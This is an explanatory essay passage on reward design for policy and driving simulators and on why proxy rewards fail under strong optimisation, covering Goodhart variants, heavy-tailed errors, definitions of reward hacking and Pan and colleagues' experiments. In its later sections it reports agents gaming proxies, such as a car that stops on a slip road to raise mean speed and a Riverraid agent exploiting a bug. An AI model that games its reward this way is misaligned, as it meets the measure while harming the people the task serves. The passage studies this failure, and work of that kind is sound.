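Each critical patient beyond the tenth adds a penalty of 0.04 points a day, so a day of full lockdown carries the same penalty as 2.5 patients without a bed. The last term discourages the government from changing the rules too often. Kompella and colleagues call their mapping from stages to costs arbitrary and say that real policymakers would use the actual economic costs.

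Deaths don't appear in this formula, so the reward doesn't fall if ten patients die. When the hospital is over capacity, a death even improves the next day's reward, because the patient no longer counts as critical. Overload is still a reasonable stand-in for deaths, since patients in an overfull hospital are more likely to die. The formula is a worse measure of the harm from closing schools. A day at stage 2 subtracts 0.035 points whether the schools have been shut for a week or a year, although learning losses build up.

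On every measure that Kompella and colleagues compared, the trained planner did better than the best hand-written plan, which locks the town down for 30 days after ten infections and then relaxes restrictions one stage at a time. But the team fitted the simulator only loosely to real data, by adjusting how fast the virus spreads until deaths peaked after about 30 days, as in Sweden. Many other settings, including how often people meet in each kind of place, are their best guesses. The experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can optimise a reward like this one, but it is far from showing that a town should want this reward optimised.

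Other researchers have made different choices. The review *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026) describes one planner that weighs infections and deaths against a fixed penalty for each day of lockdown, and another that weighs deaths against the economic benefit of letting people move around. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) bases the health part of the reward on the load on intensive care, and sets the penalties using experiments and expert feedback. *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts reward for new infections, severe cases and deaths, but adds reward for each recovery. This is risky because nobody can recover without first falling ill. If the reward for a recovery exceeded the penalty for an infection, the planner could raise its score by letting healthy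 young people catch the virus.

### Equality multiplied by productivity

Income tax poses a similar problem. High rates pay for redistribution but give people less reason to work. The standard treatment is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001, which gives the best marginal tax rate at each income:

tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here e measures how strongly people's incomes respond to tax, and a measures how thinly incomes are spread above that level. Economists can estimate both from data, but not G, the weight that society puts on an extra pound for people above that level compared with an extra pound for the average person. With a = 2 and e = 0.25, the best rate is 67% if G is 0 and 50% if G is 0.5.

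In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning instead of the formula. Their simulated workers move around a grid, gather and trade wood and stone, and build houses for coins. Some earn up to three times as much per house as others. A planner sets the rates for seven tax brackets at the start of each of ten tax years and shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers learn to maximise their own utility, which rises with money and falls with effort, while the planner learns to maximise social welfare. Because the workers and the planner keep changing each other's problem, Zheng and colleagues trained the workers first without taxes and then under largely random ones.

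One of their two definitions of social welfare is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when everyone has the same and 0 when one worker has everything. This looks like an even compromise, but multiplying it out gives a surprising result. With four workers, from the poorest (C₁) to the richest (C₄),

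equality × productivity = 2C₁ + 1.33C₂ + 0.67C₃ + 0 × C₄.

An extra coin counts three times as much for the poorest worker as for the second richest, and not at all for the richest. The planner still has a reason to keep the richest worker busy, because that worker pays tax and buys materials from the others. Effort isn't counted, so a town that earned the same coins by working twice as hard would get the same score. Some people would endorse these weights, but few would guess them from the objective's name.

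Zheng and colleagues' other definition adds up everyone's utility, which does include effort, and weights each person by the inverse of their income. In a world with four workers, the planner beat the Saez tax by 12% on equality times productivity and by 8% on weighted utility. With ten workers, the margins were 8.6% and 2%. An earlier version, also called *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% gain on equality times productivity. Compared with no taxes, equality rose by 47% and productivity fell by 11%.

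The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. In the simulation, a higher rate on the best-paid builder led her to buy less wood and stone, which cut the incomes of the workers who gathered them. In a simpler economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner's taxes were almost the same as the formula's.

The main weakness is the simulated economy. Its four or ten workers on a grid can't emigrate, hide income, start a company or stay in education, and the government spends nothing on hospitals or roads. High earners did learn to shift income between years to pay less tax, but only because the simulation allowed it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the planner's lead depends on workers not responding in ways outside the modelled actions, and on how welfare is defined.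 Zheng and colleagues' own results show how much the definition matters. The Saez tax always beat a version of the US federal tax on weighted utility, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions aren't meant for any real economy.

### Objectives written in plain language

Newer planners use language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that one improved equality without a substantial loss of productivity. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers with incomes drawn from US census data and personalities written as text, such as an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. A planner built on a small Llama model proposed tax rates and repeatedly revised them based on the resulting welfare. It raised welfare by 93% compared with US federal rates, and a search starting from its solution raised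 it by 114%.

These gains are hard to interpret because each worker in this experiment also judged whether the taxes were satisfactory, and dissatisfaction could halve the worker's utility. The 93% therefore partly measures how well the taxes suited opinions the researchers put into the prompts.

A designer can also describe the goal in words instead of a formula. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan (2026), in *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics*, asked GPT-5 nano to act as the mayor of a city of one million and choose a level of business restrictions each week. They instructed it to balance health with the economy and to keep the city open unless case numbers clearly justified restrictions, but did not specify how much weight to give each goal. Adding a paragraph to the prompt about how epidemics spread cut the year's infections by about a third.

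Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan describe this as better decision-making, but they measured infections, forecast errors and the reduction in transmission, not economic cost. In the version where only the government's restrictions slowed the virus, the informed mayor acted earlier and more aggressively. Someone who took seriously the instruction to keep the city open might call that worse. The result is more convincing in the version where residents also became cautious on their own, because infections fell by a third with little change in the average reduction in transmission. Plain language makes an objective easier for the public to read, but it leaves the trade-off to the model.

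### Lives or life-years

Adding deaths to PandemicSimulator's reward would not make it neutral, because the ranking of policies could depend on whether the reward counted deaths or years of life lost. Suppose 1,000 people die under plan A, each losing 10 years of life, and 700 die under plan B, each losing 20. Plan B has 300 fewer deaths but 4,000 more lost years of life (14,000 rather than 10,000).

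Both counts treat people equally, in different senses. Counting deaths gives every person the same weight, so a man with a month to live matters as much as a newborn, while counting life-years gives every year the same weight, so the newborn matters hundreds of times more. A compromise would assign F penalty points to each death and one to each year lost. Plan A then scores 1,000F + 10,000 and plan B scores 700F + 14,000, so plan B is better if F is above 13.3. Anyone choosing between the plans has to decide, at least roughly, whether each death should count for more than 13 life-years on top of the years lost.

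### What governments pay to prevent a death

Most American agencies count lives and value them using the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which is based on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. Economists estimate it from wages in dangerous jobs or from surveys that ask people what they would pay. For example, if workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year for $1,420 more in annual pay, 10,000 such workers together receive $14.2 million for one expected death, so the VSL is $14.2 million.

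That is also the official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department has since updated for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. If a new crash barrier would save two lives over its lifetime, the department can count a benefit of about $28 million before discounting and compare it with the cost.

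Many people object to putting a price on a life. The usual reply is that governments can't avoid it. A state that rejects a $30 million barrier expected to save one life has implicitly valued that life at less than $30 million. The value of a statistical life (VSL) also applies to small risks spread over many people, not to deciding whether to rescue a trapped miner.

A stronger objection is that willingness to pay depends on wealth. Applied literally, the method would put the safest roads in the richest towns. Agencies avoid this by using one average for everyone, which is fairer but departs from the preferences that are supposed to justify the method. The estimates are also uncertain, since workers may not know their risks or may have no better job to choose.

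Age causes the most trouble. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in an analysis of air pollution, and the outcry has kept agencies away from the idea since. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million, but it withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission argued that the evidence came from only four surveys, and repeated an economist's complaint that a child's value would halve on their 18th birthday. It also cited a warning from Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi that an agency could pick whatever multiple made its preferred rule look worthwhile.

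The withdrawal is defensible because the evidence for doubling was thin. But the single value that replaced it also favours one plan, because it ranks plan B above plan A.

### A year in good health

Health services more often count *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs). Each year of life gets a weight, from 1 for full health to 0 for a state as bad as being dead, and the QALYs are the sum of the weights. Researchers find the weights by asking people to trade years of life for better health. If someone thinks ten years with severe arthritis are as good as eight healthy ones, the weight is 0.8. A treatment that completely relieves the arthritis for ten years then adds two QALYs.

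NICE, the body that recommends which treatments the English health service should fund, for many years looked for a cost of no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025 the British government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000. The UK Treasury's guidance on public spending uses £70,000 per QALY, in 2020–21 prices. NICE's range is meant to reflect the health that other patients lose when the budget pays for a new drug, while the Treasury's figure reflects what people would pay for a healthy year.

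The main objection to QALYs is that they give less value to saving a disabled person's life. If each year of a disabled person's life has a weight of 0.6, extending her life by ten years produces 6 QALYs, while the same extension for a healthy person produces 10. Oregon faced this objection when it tried to rank treatments for its public insurance scheme. Its first list, in 1990, relied on cost-effectiveness and placed dental caps above surgery for appendicitis. Officials revised the list, but in 1992 the federal government rejected the new version because the surveys behind it undervalued disabled people's lives.

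Defenders of QALYs reply that the same weights direct money towards disabled people when a treatment improves their health, and that an analyst can count added years of life at full weight for everyone. Full weighting stops the measure from valuing an added year less because a patient is disabled. But it also gives a drug that extends life in good health the same score as one that extends life by the same amount in constant pain, which many patients would dispute.

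Maximising QALYs also favours the young, who have more years to lose. Some philosophers welcome this, because an 80-year-old has already had most of a full life and a 20-year-old hasn't. Others answer that the rest of a person's life matters just as much to them at any age. The two sides can therefore disagree about plans A and B even if they agree on all the numbers.

### When citizens disagree about the goal

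A designer of self-driving cars could use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to price the risk of a fatal crash. At the current American rate of about one death per 100 million miles, that risk costs about 14 cents a mile. If a mile of travel were worth a dollar more than staying at home, driving would break even with staying parked at one death every 14 million miles, about seven times the current death rate. The VSL is a lenient standard for letting a car on the road, though far stricter than the rewards that Knox and colleagues surveyed.

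People would argue about that number, but they mostly agree about its purpose. Almost everyone prefers a parked car to a crashed one, so a reward that ranks the crash higher is wrong by almost anyone's standard. Fewer comparisons between public policies have such an agreed answer. Everyone can reject a plan that causes more deaths, more school closures and lower incomes than another, but when each plan is better on some outcome, the ranking depends on whose objective counts as the true reward.

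PandemicSimulator's reward treats a day of full lockdown as equal to 2.5 patients without a hospital bed. In the simulated town, a man with damaged lungs may think that is about right, while a hair salon owner who could lose her business might equate the day with ten such patients. The same reward would then be correct by his values and misspecified by hers. More accurate data on the virus wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about how bad a lockdown is compared with a shortage of beds.

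In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) test a way of learning rewards from preferences. They use two versions of the "ground truth" reward for the same epidemic. One trades infections off against restrictions, while the other favours strict, steady lockdowns even when few people are infected, so a planner that perfectly maximised one would do badly on the other.

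Some political disagreements are about facts rather than values. Much of the argument over lockdowns, for example, concerned facts such as how many infections closing a school prevents, and a good simulator could narrow that disagreement. Separating factual disputes from disputes about values would be useful in itself, because people often defend a value by exaggerating a fact.

### Who sets the weights

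One option is to fix a social welfare function in advance and apply it to every decision. An agency does roughly this when it uses one value of a statistical life (VSL) for all its rules. A fixed function makes decisions consistent and lets outsiders check the arithmetic. It also stops officials from adjusting the weights to suit each case, a practice that worried Kniesner and Viscusi.

But someone has to choose the function, and voting may not produce one. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank a long school closure, a short one and none. The first prefers long, then short, then none. The second prefers short, then none, then long, and the third prefers none, then long, then short. Two groups out of three prefer long to short, two prefer short to none, and two prefer none to long, so each option loses to another by a majority vote. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method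 of combining rankings of three or more options avoids such problems and also meets a few mild conditions. Adding up utilities avoids this result by using how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. But it requires comparing one person's loss with another's, as Zheng and colleagues did when they weighted people by inverse income.

Another option is to train several planners with different weights and let elected politicians choose among the resulting plans. The epidemic study that used intensive care data from England already reports outcomes for a range of cost settings. A comparison for the simulated town could show each plan's deaths, days without a spare hospital bed, weeks of closed schools and lost income, including outcomes left out of every planner's reward. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, similarly argues that simulations for public policy should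 help people explore possibilities instead of giving them an answer, and that better accuracy alone won't make people trust them.

A menu also has weaknesses. Whoever builds it decides which outcomes appear, and the simulator's errors affect every plan on it. Voters can also choose a plan that sacrifices a minority. In one of Karten and colleagues' experiments, three workers simulated by language models elected one of themselves to set taxes each year. Two of them kept electing each other and left the third with about 25% less utility. This is weak evidence about real electorates, but the danger is familiar, and constitutions address it by preventing a majority from choosing some options.

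The remaining option is to ask a representative group of citizens to set the weights after hearing evidence and debating it. NICE did something similar with its Citizens Council, which advised it in the early 2000s against valuing health more at some ages than at others. Deliberation gives people time to discover that "equality times productivity" gives no weight to the richest person's money. But deliberation is slow, and the result can depend on who attends and how the organisers word the question.

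A fixed function suits thousands of similar choices, such as which junctions to rebuild, where consistency matters and no single choice is decisive. Closing a country's schools is a rare decision that leaves some people much worse off, so elected politicians should choose openly from a menu of plans and answer for their choice. Deliberation could help with either kind of decision, but people who set weights in the abstract can't foresee everything an optimiser will do with them. They should see the resulting plans and be able to change the weights before anyone acts on the plans.

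## Why a good proxy fails under strong optimisation

Even a reward whose weights everyone accepts can produce a bad result under strong optimisation. Goodhart's law describes this problem but doesn't explain it. Researchers have since worked out several ways a good proxy can fail, and some conditions under which it doesn't.

### Four ways for a proxy to part from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together.

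The *regressional* mechanism is the simplest. Selecting for a high score also selects for luck. If a company tests many versions of its driving software in a simulator and releases the one with the fewest crashes, that version was probably both good and lucky enough to get easy traffic. It will tend to do worse on the road than in the test, even though nobody cheated.

The *extremal* mechanism appears when optimisation moves a system outside the range in which people observed the proxy working. Sometimes the designer's model was too simple. A car's stopping distance grows roughly in proportion to its speed at low speeds but much faster at high speeds, so a following gap based on data from city streets would be far too short on a motorway. In other cases the world itself behaves differently at the extreme. Letting more cars onto a motorway each minute gets more people to work until the road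 is full, and then it causes a jam.

In the *causal* mechanism, someone changes the proxy without changing what made it informative. Careful drivers brake gently because they anticipate danger, but forcing a car to brake gently doesn't teach it to do the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward may come to favour length, and selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

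The *adversarial* mechanism involves another party with different aims. If a city gave robotaxi permits to the companies with the lowest crash rates in its official simulator, each company would have a reason to tune its software to that simulator.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be useful, and that the regressional mechanism doesn't seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection has some force, because Goodhart wrote about a statistical relationship collapsing under pressure, whereas the regressional mechanism selects for luck, which leads to disappointment but not necessarily to harm.

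### When the score is partly luck

Write the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance. Nothing then distinguishes V from X except its name, so on average each accounts for half the score:

expected V, given a score of u = u/2.

Scores and true values are measured here in standard deviations of true quality. If the company tests 10 versions of its software, the highest-scoring version will have an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 versions, the score rises to 4.6 and the true value to 2.3, and with a million they reach 6.9 and 3.4. The gap between score and true value keeps growing, but the true value also rises, so the company is right to test more versions.

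*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to overcome, using Bayes' rule to estimate the true value, V, from the score. The expected true value is the score multiplied by the variance of V and divided by the sum of the variances of V and the error. Suppose a company tests two versions of its driving software, and V has a variance of 1. One version scores 8 in a short test whose error has a variance of 3, and the other scores 6 in a longer test whose error has a variance of 1. Their expected true values are 2 and 3, so the company should release the version with the lower score.

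### When a few errors are enormous

That reassuring result depends on the shape of the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The table compares a normal error with a heavy-tailed one. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and V is normal as before. (The heavy-tailed error has a density proportional to 1/(1 + x²)².)

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
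|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

At low scores the heavy-tailed error does no damage, because most of its values are small. Above a score of about 3, a higher score means a lower expected true value. If the true value and the error were both normally distributed, a score of 10 would most likely combine a large true value with a large error, because a single enormous value of either is much rarer. When the error is heavy-tailed, one enormous error is more likely than any such combination, so the version that scores 10 is probably ordinary software that the simulator scored far too high.

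In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result for proxies whose error is independent of the true value and (slightly more than) heavy-tailed, when the true value has a finite mean and a much thinner tail. As the selection threshold rises, the expected true value of the candidates that pass falls back to the average of all candidates, so the selection achieves nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise finds a negative correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

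This matters for road safety because a few rare events cause much of the harm. Suppose a highway agency has rebuilt 1,000 junctions and ranks the designs by how much the cost of crashes fell, valuing each death at $14.2 million. Most designs saved about $1 million. At one junction, a coach crash killed 20 people the year before the work began, which adds $284 million to the apparent saving. That design ranks first even if it did nothing, and the agency may copy it across the country. Ranking more junctions would make the problem worse, because a larger sample would include more such accidents.

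The agency could count any crash as at most one death. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the score prevents this kind of failure, but they warn against it when the true value is itself heavy-tailed. A share-trading agent with capped rewards, for example, would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses. With the cap, the highway agency would treat a coach crash that kills 20 people as no worse than a crash that kills one.

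Kwa and colleagues also show that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often penalise an agent for departing from its base policy, the ordinary behaviour under which they judged that the proxy was good. They measure the departure by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same actions. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no divergence from the base policy.

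Suppose that under the base policy, the chance of a proxy score above t is 1/t³, so a score above 1,000 occurs once in a billion trips. An agent that gets such a score once in 1,000 trips raises its average score by about 1 or more, with a divergence from the base policy of only 0.013. An agent that gets a score above a million once in a million trips gains as much with a divergence of 0.00003. Each agent behaves like the base policy on its other trips, so its true reward hardly changes.

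The proof for whole policies covers tasks such as writing text, in which the result of each action is certain and the return depends only on the final state. Traffic doesn't fit that description. The proof also shows only that such policies exist, and training might never find them.

### When the error depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful theorem. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently thin tail, and the true value has no upper limit, then harder selection raises the expected true value without limit. They sampled the scores of two reward models for language and found them mostly consistent with thin tails. This result is encouraging for language models but isn't evidence about driving simulators or crash statistics.

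Independence may be the harder condition to meet. Suppose a simulator scores very good and very bad software exactly, but is unreliable about software within one standard deviation of the average. For that middle group its error is normal with a variance of 4. The error is zero on average at every level of quality, and its tail is thin. Yet a score of 10 requires either software ten standard deviations better than average or a middling version with an error of at least 9, which is only 4.5 standard deviations of the error. The second is far more likely, so the expected true value never rises much above 1, however high the score. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised this example, give the limit as 0, but it works out as 1.)

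Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence may explain why harder optimisation made language models worse in the experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, even though the reward models they tested seem to have thin tails. They also allow for other explanations. A safety engineer therefore needs to know which kinds of driving a simulator gets wrong, as well as how large its errors are.

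### What happens to the things a reward leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any random error. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a world where people value several attributes, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all of them.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content, but the same arithmetic applies to a city. Suppose residents care equally about traffic speed, reliable journey times, pedestrian safety and clean air. The true reward is the sum of the city's scores on these four measures, and limited space and money keep the sum of the squared scores at or below 100. The city's traffic system maximises only speed plus reliability.

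| Stage | Speed | Reliability | Pedestrian safety | Clean air | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes residents better off, because traffic was so slow that faster journeys are worth some lost safety. Then it makes them worse off. In the last step, the proxy rises by about 0.1 while the true reward falls by nearly 2. An official who judged the system midway would have had good reason to let it continue.

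Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions this decline is unavoidable, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever route the agent takes. The proxy must stay fixed and omit at least one attribute entirely, and the agent must raise the proxy as far as possible. More of any attribute must be better, but must also use up some of a limited resource. Extreme trade-offs must be either impossible or unacceptable. (Formally, the set of feasible states at least as good as any chosen level must be *compact*, meaning closed and bounded.) This tends to hold when each further improvement in an attribute matters less or uses more of the resource. Finally, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, in which case the true reward ends up below any chosen level.

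The last condition separates dangerous omissions from harmless ones. A driving reward that counts progress and collisions, but not how much room the car gives cyclists, encourages the car to pass as close as it can without touching them. If the car is forced to obey a law requiring 1.5 metres of clearance, the loss is limited. Leaving the passenger's choice of radio station out of the reward can't do much damage.

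The theorem also requires the agent to optimise the proxy fully. By this reasoning, a planner rewarded only for keeping hospital admissions down would eventually close every school permanently, since any closure that prevents one admission improves its score. A planner that can only choose among a few moderate plans could not do this. The theorem would not apply if the proxy gave schooling a small weight instead of none. That would be misweighting, and the harm would depend on the size of the error.

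### Two definitions of reward hacking

These results describe how true reward can fall, but researchers disagree about when a fall counts as reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start from pairs of policies. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy and J₂(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

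J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ improves the proxy but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, meaning that raising it can never lower the true reward.

Almost no useful proxy meets this standard. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can follow any policy, including ones that act at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. To see why, suppose a taxi can complete a trip, cancel it at once, or cancel after keeping the passenger waiting for an hour. The true rewards are 10, 2 and 0. The proxy gives 10 for a completed trip and 0 for either kind of cancellation, so it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

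A taxi that completes 10% of its trips and keeps everyone else waiting has a higher proxy return than one that always cancels at once (1 against 0), but a lower true return (1 against 2). The proxy is hackable because it ignores the difference between cancelling a trip and keeping the passenger waiting. Restricting the agent to policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because small random mixtures of those policies cause the same problem.

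If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning two of them is safe, but rewarding it for only one is not, because it would then prefer cleaning that room to cleaning the other two. They accept that their definition of unhackability is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

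Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a more practical standard, which depends on a base policy π₀. Let P be the proxy reward and T the true reward for a given state and action. Their averages under the base policy are P̄ and T̄, and their standard deviations are σ_P and σ_T. A reward function qualifies as a proxy if

r = average under π₀ of [(P − P̄)/σ_P × (T − T̄)/σ_T] > 0.

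This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. In the situations that the base policy meets, the proxy reward must tend to be high when the true reward is high. Reward hacking then occurs if an agent optimised for the proxy ends up with a policy π whose true return is below the base policy's:

J₂(π) < J₂(π₀).

By this test, average speed qualifies as a proxy for short commutes, because human drivers hardly ever raise it by blocking slip roads. The first condition also excludes rewards that were never sensible. A taxi rewarded for long delays would produce long delays, but this would be a badly chosen goal, not a hacked proxy.

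The two definitions classify a mediocre reward differently. Suppose a taxi company's current software has a true return of 50, the best possible software would have 100, and training on the proxy produces software with 55. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the proxy is hackable because it ranks the new software above software that is better for passengers. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no hacking has occurred because 55 is better than 50, though a result of 49 would count as hacking.

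Laidlaw and colleagues seem right that a modest improvement shouldn't count as hacking, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts their definition, describing it as less strict. The definition's weakness is that its result depends on the base policy. If the company compared its new software with human drivers whose true return was 60, the same 55 would count as hacking. A government that compared its epidemic planner with doing nothing could excuse almost any plan. The definition also counts a reward as a proxy if it has any positive correlation with the true reward, however weak.

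The strict definition of unhackability is still useful when nobody knows which optimiser will use a reward or how strongly it will optimise. An unhackable reward would be safe with any optimiser. The theorem shows that designers can't expect to have such a reward, so they need to limit the policies an agent can choose or how far it optimises.

### When an optimiser can safely stop

As agents optimise a proxy harder, the true reward often rises and then falls, but not always. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, using randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward ended below its peak as optimisation increased. Because the rewards were random, this figure isn't an estimate of how often real designers will fail.

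"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" explains geometrically why a good proxy can fail under strong optimisation. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is an arrow, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in the arrow's direction. If the arrows for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, an agent that starts inside the solid and follows the proxy's arrow also raises the true reward. When it reaches a face, it must change direction and move along the face, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

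In a two-dimensional example, a traffic controller has six units of green-light time to allocate. Making commutes one unit faster takes two units of that time. Raising the readings of the city's speed sensors by one unit, with no benefit to commuters, takes one. The true reward counts only the improvement in commutes, while the proxy adds the improvement in commutes to the increase in sensor readings. The proxy therefore weights the two equally, and its direction is 45 degrees from the true reward's.

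The controller first raises both commuters' time savings and the sensor readings by two units, which uses up the budget. The proxy is now 4 and the true reward is 2. To raise the proxy further, the controller has to take time back from commuters. Each unit it takes back frees enough of the budget for two more units of sensor readings, so the proxy rises by one and the true reward falls by one. At the end, the proxy is 6 and commuters have gained nothing.

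Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping at the turn. The designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two arrows, and stops the agent before the first step for which

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow.

In the example, the arrow has a length of about 1.41, so with θ = 45° the right-hand side is 1. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the second only 0.45, so the rule stops the controller at the turn, with a true reward of 2. Applying the rule doesn't require the true reward, because it stops the controller as soon as any reward within the permitted angle could start to fall.

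In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, this cautious rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. It can do worse than unlimited optimisation when the true reward would have kept rising. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential, which could include driving and epidemic control. They also found that falls were milder when agents gave less weight to later rewards, though in both fields this could mean ignoring harms that appear late.

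The guarantee depends on how accurately the designer estimates the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the designer of the traffic controller believed that the angle was at most 15 degrees, the right-hand side would be 0.37, and the controller would keep optimising the proxy until commuters had lost everything they had gained. In a large problem, it is also difficult to calculate how often a policy visits each state. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, but the experts would have to judge situations that ordinary driving never produces.

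More recent theory provides a guarantee for limited optimisation and shows where it ends. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under a base policy. If the agent stays within situations that the base policy visits, they can calculate a lower limit on how much its true reward changes. If that limit is above zero and the assumed correlation is right, the agent is certain to have improved. In situations that the base policy never visits, the correlation places no restriction on the true reward, which could be arbitrarily low. For example, if nobody in a company's recorded driving ever mounts the pavement, the correlation between its proxy and the true reward is the same whether mounting the pavement is a nuisance or a disaster.

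## Experiments with simulated traffic, epidemics and insulin

In a simulation, researchers can write down a true reward, hide it from the agent during training, and check afterwards how much of it the agent achieved. Pan and colleagues used this method to test whether more capable agents do more damage when trained on a bad proxy reward. They built nine misspecified proxies in four simulators, trained agents of different sizes on each proxy, and scored the agents' behaviour by the true reward.

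The traffic simulator mixes a few computer-controlled cars with cars that follow a standard model of human driving. One road layout has a slip road joining a highway, and another narrows from four lanes to one. The epidemic simulator is PandemicSimulator, the model town built by Kompella and colleagues. In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies. The insulin simulator represents a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the agent uses the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses to decide how much insulin to give.

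| Simulator | True reward | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as agents grew? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | As above | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | As above | Uses mean speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | As above | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
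| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Penalises the health cost too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | As above | Ignores the political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points, with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Low cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

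The penalty for shooting did no harm overall, though it seems a poor fit for a shooting game. Larger agents steered better, so they survived longer while shooting less, and they earned points for each checkpoint they passed. Some agents hacked the proxy by exploiting a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. "No" in the table therefore describes only the overall trend.

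### The car that never merges

The clearest failure involved cars on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are travelling along the highway at 30 m/s when a controlled car arrives. If they slow to 27 m/s to let it in, all 21 cars travel at 27 m/s. If the controlled car stops on the slip road, the others stay at 30 m/s and the mean speed is 20 × 30 / 21 = 28.6 m/s. An agent rewarded for mean speed therefore earns more by stopping the car.

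The mean commute is shorter when the car merges. Every driver then covers 2,700 metres in 100 seconds, whereas if the car stops, 20 drivers take 90 seconds and one is stuck. Counting the stuck car as 1,000 seconds gives a mean of (20 × 90 + 1,000) / 21 = 133 seconds. Mean speed understates the stuck driver's delay because one stationary car can lower the mean by only about 1.4 m/s, while that car's travel time can grow without limit.

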